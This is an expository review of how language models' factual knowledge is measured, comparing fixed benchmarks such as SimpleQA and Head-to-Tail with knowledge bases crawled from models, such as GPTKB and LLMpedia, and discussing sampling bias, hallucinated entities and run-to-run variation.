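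They found that 16 of those 99 questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A difficulty filter can increase the share of such questions, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong, which makes the questions look hard enough to pass. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong reference answers and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions left for human reviewers to check. The 3% is only an assumption, so the match with the 16 in 99 is a coincidence, but a filter can multiply even a modest error rate several times in this way.

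### Popularity

A filter for difficulty tends to favour obscure facts but does not control how obscure they are. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) set the mix of popular and obscure entities directly. They took general facts from DBpedia and others from the film database IMDb, the book site Goodreads and two catalogues of academic publications. They measured an entity's popularity by votes or views where they could, and otherwise by how much the source recorded about it, such as the number of works by an author.

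Sun and colleagues then ranked the entities of each type from most to least popular and divided the list into a "head", a "torso" and a "tail", each with a third of the total popularity. For IMDb, the head contains only 767 titles and the torso 4,113, while the tail contains about 7.5 million. They used templates to write equal numbers of questions about randomly chosen entities from each part, and told the models to answer "unsure" when not confident.

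GPT-4, the best of the 16 models they tested, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Questions about | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Academic publishing | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| General facts (DBpedia) | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| All | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |

GPT-4 scored 41.7% overall on the film questions, but this figure depends heavily on giving the three parts equal weight. More than 98% of the films and film people in IMDb are in the tail. If each part counted in proportion to the number of entities in it, GPT-4 would score only 11 or 12%. Each part attracts a third of the votes, so the equal weighting is closer to what someone would experience if they asked about films in proportion to their popularity. The lower figure is closer to the share of IMDb that GPT-4 had learned. Sun and colleagues wanted a compromise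 because they had no query logs to show what users ask and no source that covers the world's knowledge evenly.

The popularity of the relation had a less consistent effect than the popularity of the entity. On the general questions, GPT-4 did better with common relations than with rare ones (42.9% against 36.8%), but ChatGPT did worse (18.6% against 22.3%). All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones recall obscure facts more often. In 2025, Haas and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA Verified, which mostly asks about niche topics. GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%.

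FACT-BENCH covers only the most and least popular quarters of triples in each of its 20 subject areas, leaving out the middle half. This makes the effect of popularity easy to see, but the average score may differ from accuracy on all the triples. Suppose a model answers 80% of the top quarter and 40% of the bottom quarter correctly, for a score of 60%. Its accuracy on all the triples would be 67.5% if it answered 75% of the middle half correctly, and 52.5% if it answered 45% correctly.

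The meaning of "unpopular" also depends on the source. Even the least popular subjects in FACT-BENCH have Wikipedia articles, whereas IMDb's tail includes millions of titles that hardly anyone has voted on. The gap between popular and unpopular facts in one benchmark is therefore not directly comparable to the gap in another.

Yuan and colleagues found that the type of relation also predicted a model's accuracy well, while the subject area predicted it rather poorly. Models did well on questions about countries and badly on questions about dates. If a designer balances history, sport and music but asks mainly for dates, models may therefore score much lower than if the designer had asked mainly for countries.

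### Language and region

Zahra and colleagues found that 362 SimpleQA questions, or 8.4% of the benchmark, concern the Global South, roughly Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those, one in every 37 SimpleQA questions, ask when a municipality was founded. Without the questions about Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

They trace the 117 questions to a single contributor. Haas and colleagues, who counted 119, also suspected that such clusters came from individual trainers, but noted that OpenAI had released no information on who wrote which questions. They suggested that the trainers' incentives were to blame, and a list of municipalities is a quick way to produce questions. If so, the cluster illustrates the designers' limits, though the trainer may have known many other things worth asking and had little reason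 to vary the questions.

The sources are even more concentrated. According to the audit, 39.6% of the links that trainers gave as evidence lead to English Wikipedia, 59.4% to other English-language sources, and 1% to Wikipedia in other languages. Nearly half of the links in that last group lead to Spanish articles about Colombian municipalities.

Translating a benchmark changes the language of the questions but not the facts they ask about. Zahra and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU in which 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge and 84.9% of the geography questions focused on North America or Europe. The ranking of models changed when Singh and colleagues looked at the culturally sensitive questions separately. This is evidence against assuming that a model which leads on one part of a benchmark will lead on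 the others, though it only compares questions within the benchmark and does not test facts the benchmark leaves out.

Another approach is to build a new benchmark in a different language. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) introduced the first Chinese benchmark of short factual questions and reported results for more than 40 models. It can include facts that American trainers would be unlikely to think of. However, like the original SimpleQA, it favors questions with short answers that do not change, so it has the same difficulties with contested knowledge.

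It is less clear what a fair distribution would be. *Mining the Mind* examined the 100 million statements that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-4.1. Among the nationalities in these statements, 31.5% were American and 3.6% Indian, although Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and Indians about 18%. The prompts were in English, which probably increased the imbalance. Still, a benchmark that reflected what GPT-4.1 knows might well need more questions about Americans than about Indians.

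Zahra and colleagues instead want to find out whether a score is meaningful for the people who will use the model. They think a benchmark should reflect what those people know and need, even where the model knows very little. Adding questions about Indian villages would serve this aim however well the model answered them, but it would reduce availability bias only to the extent that the model knows, or falsely believes, something about those villages.

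### Size

All these benchmarks are small compared with the knowledge they sample. LAMA's size, about 50,000 facts, comes from *Mining the Mind*, and the other figures in this table come from the papers and web pages that present each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | Facts or questions |
|---|---|---|
| WD-KNOWN | Wikidata | 3,992,386 |
| LAMA | Mostly Wikidata | about 50,000 |
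| FACT-BENCH | Wikidata, checked against Wikipedia | 20,000 |
| Head-to-Tail | DBpedia and four specialist databases | 18,171 |
| MMLU | Exams, courses and textbooks | 15,908 |
| SimpleQA | Trainers hired by OpenAI | 4,326 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academics and other experts | 2,500 |
| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA | 1,000 |

The collection of statements from GPT-4.1 is about 25 times as large as WD-KNOWN and 23,000 times as large as SimpleQA. *Mining the Mind* reports that about a quarter of the statements from GPT-4.1 are wrong.

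WD-KNOWN has about 97,000 triples for each of its 41 relations. Head-to-Tail has about 43 questions for each of its 423 question templates, so it covers about ten times as many kinds of fact with less than a hundredth as many questions.

### How designers usually choose

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks choose their questions and justify their claims. They focused on construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with the help of GPT-4o mini, then had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks that remained.

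Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% relied on it alone. For 39.3%, the designers chose material at least partly because it was easy to get, which Bean and colleagues call convenience sampling. Designers wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% and reused data from older benchmarks for 42.6%, with some doing both. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Evidence of validity was offered for 53.4%, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

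These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, including reasoning and programming, so the proportions for knowledge benchmarks alone may differ. The reviewers' judgements were also only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two of them examined, agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA.

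The figure for reuse matters because a benchmark built from an older one's questions has the same limits. SimpleQA Verified, for example, can contain only topics that OpenAI's trainers thought of. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils that does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses its questions would not show how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models tend to find difficult.

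## Extracting a model's knowledge without a list of questions

Researchers can reach questions that benchmark designers might not think of by drawing new questions from the model's own answers. A researcher asks the model for facts about one entity, then asks about each of the other entities those facts mention, and continues. This process is called knowledge materialization when the researcher stores the answers as a knowledge base or an encyclopedia.

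A researcher who works this way still has to choose a starting point, a prompt, and rules for which answers to follow up and when to stop, and these choices matter a good deal.

### Crawling outward from one entity

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, built what they believed was the first such system that could start from just one entity. They called the process crawling, after the programs that find web pages by following links, and tried it on a version of GPT-3.

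Given the subject Alan Turing, the program first prompts GPT-3 for his other names. It then gives the model seven Wikidata entities with their relations, followed by Turing's name, and the model generates relations for him, such as "place of birth" and "educated at". GPT-3 also rephrases each relation in up to three ways. Next, the program prompts GPT-3 for the objects of each relation. For "educated at", GPT-3 generates King's College and Sherborne School. The program accepts an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. It then repeats the process with the accepted objects as subjects.

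To discourage wrong answers, Cohen and colleagues put ten worked examples in the prompt that asks for objects. Five were questions GPT-3 had answered correctly. The other five were questions it had got wrong, such as where the footballer Ferydoon Zandi was born, and the prompt gave "Don't know" as the answer to these.

They tested the program on 100 entities from 25 categories, including politicians, paintings and foods. Without the rephrasing and the "Don't know" examples, 54.6% of the facts were correct after one hop (the facts about the starting entity) and 43.4% after two. The full procedure raised these figures to 83.3% and 82.0%. For 20 very famous entities, the full procedure achieved 91.5% and 90.9%.

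Recall was harder to measure because there is no complete list of GPT-3's knowledge about Turing. Wikidata could not serve as one, since it lacked many of the correct facts GPT-3 produced. Cohen and colleagues therefore reported the number of verified facts, which they describe as recall "without the denominator". They stopped at two hops partly because of the cost and partly because a wrong object becomes a subject at the next hop, and the facts about it are likely to be wrong too.

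Wikidata still had some influence, since all seven examples of suitable relations came from it. But GPT-3 also produced facts that, according to Cohen and colleagues, Wikidata's relations don't cover, such as the Boston Celtics' number of championships (17) and, repeatedly, the mascots of sports teams.

### From two hops to millions of entities

Cohen and colleagues' program needs many prompts for every entity. Hu and colleagues reduced this to one, which made it affordable to continue for millions of entities. Their prompt names a subject and asks GPT-4o-mini to return all the facts it knows about it as triples. When they gave no guidance on quantity, the model returned far fewer triples than it could state correctly. A fixed number would not have worked, because the model knows much more about Albert Einstein than about most people. They therefore told the model that there may be 50 to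 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The model is supposed to return an empty list if it does not know the subject.

They started from Vannevar Bush, the engineer mentioned earlier, because he had imagined a system of linked documents long before the web. His triples include his affiliation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and his birthplace, Everett, Massachusetts. MIT leads to the physicist Richard Feynman, an alumnus, and Feynman leads to the Manhattan Project. Another path runs through Massachusetts to the Boston Tea Party. *The Times* and *The New Republic* are also within three hops. Nobody had to think of these topics in advance, and none is an obvious one to ask about when the subject is a computing pioneer.

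A filter allows only objects that are named entities to join the queue of new subjects. Bush's date of birth stays in the knowledge base as a fact about him, but the program does not then query the model about "March 11, 1890". Early attempts without a good filter drifted into translations and other facts about words. The filter was spaCy, a standard language-processing program, in the first version of the paper and a language model in the revised version.

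The program expanded breadth-first, querying the model about everything one hop from Bush before anything two hops away. It sent subjects to OpenAI in batches of about 5,000, with up to 100 batches running at once. In the first version, Hu and colleagues prompted for 5.8 million entities and received triples for 2.9 million.

The model names relations however it likes, so the raw output has many duplicates, such as "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". The first version had 688,855 relation names. To merge them, Hu and colleagues compared each relation *R* with every more frequent relation *S*, using a numerical measure of how similar their names are in meaning. They merged *R* into *S* if

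similarity(*R*, *S*) > 1.2 × log *f*(*R*) / log *f*<sub>max</sub>,

where *f*(*R*) is the number of times *R* occurs and *f*<sub>max</sub> is the figure for the most frequent relation. If the most frequent relation occurs three million times, a relation that occurs 100,000 times needs a similarity of 0.93 to be merged, while one that occurs 100 times needs only 0.37. Relations with more than about 250,000 occurrences never disappear, because similarity cannot exceed 1.

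This left 2,133 relations, and the same rule cut 83,770 classes (types of entity, such as "film") to 367. The merged knowledge base is much easier to search. But a threshold of 0.37 is low enough that the rule can merge a rare relation into a common one with a different meaning, so the knowledge base probably contains fewer kinds of fact than the model generated.

### What GPT-4o-mini stated

The revised run took 27 hours, cost $3,500, and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* notes that Hu and colleagues stopped it at a depth of ten hops.

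To check the results, they took samples, searched the web for each item and had another language model judge it from the snippets in the search results. They could verify 74% of the entities. The snippets entailed 31% of the triples, made 61% plausible and contradicted 7%. The plausible triples are neither confirmed nor refuted, so the correct share of the knowledge base could be anywhere from 31%, if none of them are true, to about 92%, if all of them are. A snippet is only a few lines long, so it leaves out many true facts, but an invented detail can also look plausible when nothing in the snippet conflicts with it.

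The run did find facts that no question set built on Wikidata could contain, such as the hobbies and art styles described earlier. In the first version, 270,000 triples described their subjects' historical significance, which Hu and colleagues say Wikidata does not model. More than ten of the 41 triples about Bush were also missing from his Wikidata entry, including one crediting him with inventing the concept of hypertext.

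Many of the subjects were missing from Wikidata. In a random sample of 200, 24% had an entry with exactly the same name and another 6.5% returned some search result, which leaves 69.5% absent. Hu and colleagues also give a figure of 63%, which is an average of estimates for separate groups of subjects, weighted by group size. The random sample's standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two figures, but only barely. As with GPT-4.1, both figures also depend on how well the search matched names.

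### Keeping two Munichs apart

GPTKB identifies entities by name, so it merges the city of Munich with Steven Spielberg's film *Munich* and treats "New York City" and "The Big Apple" as different places. Duplicates like these inflate the number of entities and therefore any estimate of how much a benchmark has missed.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, which addresses both errors and was extracted from the newer model GPT-5.1. Each entity in it has a name, an identifier and a one-sentence description. Suppose the city of Munich is already in the knowledge base, and GPT-5.1 outputs a triple listing "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The program retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names and gives them, with their descriptions, to the cheaper model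 GPT-5-mini. The triple indicates that this Munich is not a city, so GPT-5-mini declares a new entity. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the film, and GPT-5-mini compares the film with other entities of exactly the same name. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the prompt includes its description, so GPT-5.1 generates facts about the film rather than the city in Bavaria.

The run took 70 days and cost $6,992. It reduced 2.3 million names to 1.59 million entities, with 38.4 million triples. It also separated 131,990 entities that shared a name with at least one other, including 309 university departments called "Faculty of Law". With names alone, the eurozone would have had 365 members. GPTKB 2.0 has 30, still more than the real 21, because it sometimes lists a country and its government separately.

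Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, describe a website where readers can check these decisions. It shows the paths from Vannevar Bush to any fact and the candidates that GPT-5-mini considered when it merged or separated two entities. Readers can see there, for example, that "The Big Apple" entered the knowledge base as something that contrasts with the Emerald City.

GPTKB 2.0 also looks far more accurate than its predecessor. A language model with web search judged 92.8% of 1,000 triples true, and human annotators judged 94.5% of 200 true. These figures are not directly comparable with the 31% for GPT-4o-mini, because GPTKB 2.0 came from a stronger model and the new judge could write its own search queries. The judge also saw each subject's description, and without the descriptions the share judged true fell to 80.0%. The descriptions help a judge identify which Munich a triple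 is about, for example, but GPT-5.1 wrote them, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result.

### Discovery or invention?

An entity missing from Wikidata may be something real that volunteers have not added, or something the model made up. GPT-4o-mini's subjects included the invented "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". If most of the missing 63% were also invented, GPTKB would be evidence of hallucination rather than of a gap in benchmarks.

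The figures already given rule this out if the checks are roughly right. The subtraction used earlier for GPT-4.1 also works here. Since 74% of subjects are verifiable and 37% are in Wikidata, at least 37% are verifiable but absent from Wikidata. That is about a million entities, or 59% of those absent. If 69.5% of subjects are absent instead of 63%, the minimum rises to 43.5% of all subjects.

Hu and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0 and found that 36.8% were absent from Wikidata. Of these, 90.5% were verifiable, 4.9% plausible and 4.6% unverifiable. Unverifiable entities were still rare, though more common than the 2% found in the human-checked sample of the whole knowledge base. About a third of all entities in GPTKB 2.0, roughly 530,000, are therefore verifiable and missing from Wikidata. Most of the absent entities are obscure even within GPTKB 2.0,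 where 62.5% occur only once.

Made-up entities are more common in some classes than in others. In the first version of GPTKB, a web search found the exact name of 67% of the people but only 0.5% of the US Coast Guard cutters. For 86% of the cutters, it found no support. GPT-4o-mini had repeatedly attached wrong type numbers to the names of real ships, and it had made up most of its patent numbers. Like Agents 71 and 72, these names follow an obvious pattern, so the model can continue the series without having learned anything about its members. An analyst can often spot such a series and set it aside, which matters because patents were one of the two largest classes in that version.

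An invented person with an ordinary name is harder to detect. For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues searched for the name alone, and a search for "John Martin" will always return someone. The annotators of GPTKB 2.0 also had a description of John Martin as a statesman who represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress. They could not confirm that this John Martin existed, so they marked him as plausible. The older check could have counted him as verified. But some real entities do not appear on the web, and a check of this kind will always count them as doubtful.

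A model may state false facts even about an entity confirmed to exist. GPT-4o-mini described Jorge Cham, a real cartoonist, mostly correctly but made up a name for his wife. Such errors are worth collecting in a study of models' false beliefs. It is less clear whether Agent 72 reflects a belief. If GPT-4o-mini mentioned Agent 72 only because Agent 71 had just come up, it might never do so again. Running the whole process several times is one way to find out.

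### Ten runs on ancient Babylon

Researchers ran each of the large extractions only once. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski made repetition practical by adding a topic to Hu and colleagues' prompts, so that the model returned nothing for subjects outside it. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40 index of German shares. They kept the settings identical, including a temperature of zero, which minimises randomness in the model's choice of words.

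All 30 runs ended on their own when the queue was empty. Termination had been a basic concern with the method because a model that can always invent another entity might never stop. Giordano and Razniewski then varied one setting at a time for the Babylon topic.

| What varied | Runs that ended | Entities per run | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Babylon) | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
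| Nothing (*The Big Bang Theory*) | 10 of 10 | 163 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| Nothing (DAX 40) | 10 of 10 | 274 | 0.51 | 69.0% |
| Starting entity | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature of 1 | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Language | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 0.06 | 28.1% |
| Model | 6 of 12 | 1,122 | 0.27 | 49.7% |

The figures for different models cover only the models whose runs ended, except for the count of how many did. The figures for languages compare translations into English. Exact overlap is the number of entity names that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each have 1,670 entities and share 835 of them, the overlap is 835 / 2,505, or one third. An overlap of a third between Babylon runs therefore means that about half of the names in one run appear in another. The column of close matches also counts names with nearly the same meaning, such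 as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk".

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", but their results suggest that wording explains only part of the difference between runs. The first Babylon run contained 1,060 names that the second lacked, and only 152 of these had a close match in the second. The test for a close match is strict, so they also examined 20 of the missing entities by hand. Five were in the second run under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk". Two were there but classified as ordinary text instead of entities. The other 13 were missing because the second run had no path to them. In ten cases, it never reached the entity that had led to the missing one in the first run, and in three it lacked the relation that connected the two.

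One of the 13 was Yahweh. GPT-4.1-mini certainly has information about Yahweh, but nobody asked for it in the second run. This is another case of unqueried knowledge, caused this time by a chain of answers that happened to lead elsewhere rather than by a designer who did not think of the question.

Obscure entities suffer most from this. Suppose that *m* other entities could each lead to a given one, and that each does so in a particular run with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance of reaching it is then

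1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.3, an entity that ten others could mention has a 97% chance of appearing, and an entity that only one could mention has a 30% chance. Real chains are not independent, but the Babylon runs show the expected pattern. Among entities absent from Wikidata, 48.7% had a close match in other runs, compared with 72.3% of the most popular quarter. Facts outside existing databases, which materialization is best placed to add, also vary most between runs.

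The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 12,738 appeared in at least three runs and 1,160 in all ten. Combining runs makes it possible to discard triples that appear in only one or two, which gives more stable results and should remove many one-off inventions, but also removes true facts about hard-to-reach entities. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a triple is true, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and Giordano and Razniewski did not check the triples for accuracy.

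### What still selects the facts

The starting entity makes little difference to the results, at least within a topic. Runs that began with ten different entities, from King Hammurabi to the minor goddess Tashmetum, resembled one another as closely as runs that all began with Hammurabi. General knowledge is densely connected, so most starting points soon lead to the same well-known entities. Starting from Vannevar Bush therefore probably had little effect on GPTKB's contents.

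Language had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1-mini produced 412 entities about Babylon in Turkish and 11,759 in Italian. Giordano and Razniewski halted the Italian run after 96 hours, and they had to halt the German and French runs as well. The Italian run kept generating variations on entities it already had, such as "the government of Elam" and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Machine translation explains some of the low overlap between languages. It cannot explain why the Polish run produced 1,093 entities and the Turkish run only 412, since both ended on their own.

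More recent tests show that language is only part of the explanation. The extraction tool *GPTKB Studio* lets users choose the model, topic, language and prompt. With Llama 3.3, the Babylon runs in Italian and German both ended within three hours, even when the tool identified entities by name alone. On San Francisco, Google's Gemma 4 produced 63,900 facts in Spanish and 51,200 in English. A researcher using only English, as all three large extractions did, would not have known that Spanish yielded more.

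In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, some models never stopped producing entities. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities about Babylon, including invented Wikidata identifiers and the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. DeepSeek-R1 had produced 190,000. The German model Teuken got stuck on a Babylonian royal name and repeatedly added the syllable "mu", and each longer version counted as a new entity.

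Whether a run ends depends on more than the model. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b finished Babylon in about an hour, with 960 entities. GPTKB Studio's developers ran the same model on the same topic, again using names alone, and stopped it after six hours, when it had found 7,129 entities and was still running. They used a different model to filter the entities, and the prompts may also have differed.

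If a run does not end on its own, whoever runs it chooses where to stop, and therefore what it includes. A breadth-first search omits the facts furthest from the starting point. Giordano and Razniewski found that a topic can take about 20 hops to exhaust once the search has reached it. They suggest that a run stopped at *n* hops has probably completed only the topics it reached by hop *n* − 20. By that rule, the GPT-4o-mini run, which stopped at ten hops, cannot be assumed to have completed any topic. The same applies to the later GPT-4.1 run, which took 18 days, cost $14,136 and, according to Hu and colleagues, also went to a depth of ten. The rule is cautious, since the two smaller topics needed only 8 and 11 hops. GPTKB 2.0 stopped after querying GPT-5.1 about roughly one million of the 1.59 million entities the model had mentioned, leaving more than a third unqueried.

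Finally, the prompt affects how many facts a model gives about each entity. In the first version of GPTKB, 651,000 entities had 10 triples and 86,000 had 50, and most of the rest were close to one of these numbers. Both numbers come from the prompt, which mentioned "5 or 10" facts for less popular subjects and "50 to 100" for very popular ones. These counts are unlikely to match the extent of GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. The model probably held more facts about many of these entities but stopped after giving about as many as the prompt suggested. For some obscure subjects, the prompt may instead have led the model to make up facts to reach ten.

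Models also differ greatly in how much they return for the same request. In the GPTKB Studio trials of eight models on Babylon, Llama 3.3 returned an average of 10 triples per entity and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash returned 106. The trials were short, with between 12 and 26 entities each, and some of the difference may be verbosity rather than knowledge.

Materialization therefore has its own sampling frame, which consists of the entities that a chain of answers can reach from the starting point before the run stops, given the prompt, filter and language. No one lists the facts in this frame beforehand, and it can include hobbies, art styles and entities that Wikidata lacks. But it leaves out facts that do not concern a named entity, and it favours entities that appear in answers about many other entities.

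Materialized knowledge is therefore a lower bound on what a model can state, as *GPTKB Studio* acknowledges. The 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini include false and duplicate ones, so they don't show that the model knows at least that many true facts. If the web check is accurate, a safer minimum is about 31 million, the 31% that the snippets entailed.

One run extracts only part of what a model can state, which is easiest to see on a small topic. The ten Babylon runs averaged about 11,700 triples each, and together they yielded more than four times as many. Some of the additional triples repeat the same fact in other words, and an unknown number are false.

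## Do fixed question sets miss knowledge systematically?

Razniewski's group has developed its case against fixed question sets over several papers. It comes down to four steps:

1. Designers ask only about what they anticipate.
2. Models hold a great deal of knowledge beyond that.
3. The knowledge beyond it differs from the knowledge that designers ask about.
4. A benchmark score therefore does not describe a model's knowledge as a whole.

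The conclusion depends heavily on the third step. If a model were equally accurate on every subject, 500 questions about rivers would be enough to estimate its overall accuracy, even though they covered almost none of its knowledge.

### What designers anticipate

According to *GPTKB Studio*, benchmarks can reveal only knowledge "that somebody thought to ask about". Giordano and Razniewski make this criticism only of benchmarks that people wrote by hand or helped to write. Ghosh and colleagues say only that a benchmark cannot reveal knowledge outside its scope. They apply this even to WD-KNOWN, whose subjects a program drew at random from Wikidata.

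Taken literally, the claim in *GPTKB Studio* does not hold for random draws like this one. Ghosh and colleagues' claim holds for every fixed question set, but it is nearly a truism, because a test cannot score answers to questions it does not contain. This weaker claim is enough for the argument if "what they anticipate" is replaced with "what the sampling frame contains". Whether fixed question sets miss knowledge systematically then depends on how much knowledge lies outside the frame and what kind of knowledge it is.

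### How much lies beyond the questions

The largest body of evidence is GPTKB v1.5, the knowledge base that Hu and colleagues crawled from GPT-4.1. It has 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. A paper by Ghosh and colleagues, first titled *Mining the Mind*, compares it with existing benchmarks, the largest of which, WD-KNOWN, has 3.9 million triples.

A model can state a hundred million things without knowing them. Hu and colleagues had a language model check 1,000 random triples against web search results. It judged 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were correct, 14% were incorrect, and most of the rest made no sense.

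Models also invent facts about things that do not exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 names, such as the Valdora Strait and the Milan Flying Public Transport System, and told models to return nothing for subjects they did not know. GPT-5.4 still produced 213 triples for 22 of the names, and Llama 4 Scout produced triples for 91 names.

If 75% of the triples in GPTKB v1.5 are true, GPT-4.1 still stated about 75 million true ones despite these errors. Some of them repeat each other, and Ghosh and colleagues estimate that aliases alone inflate the number of entities by at least 2%. But even if nine in ten of the true triples were repeats, the remaining 7.5 million would be nearly twice as many as WD-KNOWN contains.

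A more serious weakness of the size comparison is that a small sample can describe a very large population. Hu and colleagues estimated their figure of 75.5% for 100 million triples from only 1,000 of them, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A benchmark of 18,000 questions could describe GPT-4.1's knowledge just as well if someone could draw its questions at random from all of that knowledge.

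The important question is therefore how much of a model's knowledge lies outside the source of the questions. For benchmarks built on Wikidata, a rough answer is the earlier estimate that at least 42% of the subjects in GPTKB v1.5, or about 2.5 million, are verifiable but missing from Wikidata. Even if half of these only seem to be missing because of imperfect name matching, more than a million remain.

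### Different topics

About 20% of the 6.1 million entities in GPTKB v1.5 are people. Films and companies come next, with about 2% each. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with Wikidata, where 38% of entities are scholarly articles, 10% are humans and 7% are astronomical objects. If a benchmark designer drew entities at random from Wikidata, more than a third of the questions would be about scholarly articles.

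The relations also differ. Two of the ten most frequent in GPTKB v1.5 are "notableWork" and "notableFor", which describe people's achievements. SimpleQA's rules would exclude most questions about what someone is notable for, because they rarely have a single indisputable answer.

GPT-4.1 also stated things that hardly anyone would think to ask about. It produced 37,338 file names of logos and 32,443 of signatures, which it probably memorised from Wikipedia or Wikidata. Among its 18th-century dates, 1753 and 1758 are unusually common. Most of the triples with those dates give the year in which someone formally described a plant or animal, and Carl Linnaeus published the founding works of botanical and zoological naming in those two years.

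GPT-4.1 stated a gender for only 22% of the people in the knowledge base. Among that 22%, women outnumber men by 1.16 to 1, whereas Wikidata has about five men for every woman. But GPT-4.1 may state a woman's gender more often than a man's, so the ratio among everyone in the knowledge base could be quite different.

Ghosh and colleagues sorted a random sample of 1,000 entities into broad fields and placed 60.0% in the humanities, 23.8% in the arts and 0.2% in science. The crawl follows only named entities, so it collects facts about physicists but not about how friction works. The low share for science therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 knows little science. The knowledge base lacks much of what MMLU tests, and most of its contents fall outside MMLU.

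Fixed question sets omit some kinds of fact more than others, so the omissions are systematic. This changes how a score should be interpreted only if the model does better or worse on the kinds omitted more often.

### A million articles from memory

Saeed and Razniewski looked for such a difference with LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models write without consulting sources. For each subject, the model chooses six or seven section headings, then writes an article with links to other subjects, as on Wikipedia. A program merges different names for the same thing and drops generic links such as "engineer". The remaining links become the subjects of new articles.

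Starting from Vannevar Bush, GPT-5-mini wrote 1,008,947 articles. Of their 70 million links, 1.5% led to a new subject. A Llama model and a DeepSeek model wrote about 120,000 articles each, and smaller runs on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model. Of the 280,494 different subjects, only 7.3% appeared in all three sets. On their project page, they take this as confirmation that such knowledge is far more specific to each model than leaderboards suggest. If that were right, a single set of questions could easily favour one model by accident.

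However, much of the divergence probably comes from the crawling. The comparison stops at 120,000 subjects, long before GPT-5-mini ran out of them, and a few different links near the start can lead to quite different subjects later. In Giordano and Razniewski's repeated runs on ancient Babylon, two runs of the same model overlapped by only 0.33, while pairs of different models averaged 0.19 in LLMpedia's Babylon runs. The two projects used different methods, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a single model run three times would also have produced three rather different encyclopedias.

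To measure accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski took a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles, plus further samples at different distances from the starting point. GPT-4.1-nano extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject or, if there wasn't one, with other reputable websites. A human annotator who reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 87.9% of them.

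| GPT-5-mini's articles | Subjects with evidence | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop from the start | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three hops | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six hops | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample, subjects absent from Wikipedia | 71.8% | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

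The first version of the paper gave different figures for the random sample: 74.7% supported, 9.8% refuted and 15.5% unverifiable. The project page still shows 74.7%. In the latest version, the instructions for GPT-4.1-nano are to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, not if the evidence doesn't mention it.

A second set of results helps show what this rule changed. Both versions report on 1,000 articles about heavily edited Wikipedia topics, apparently the same articles, since their average length is identical. The refuted share fell from 8.4% to 0.8%, the unverifiable share rose from 7.6% to 13.3%, and the supported share rose from 84.0% to 86.0%.

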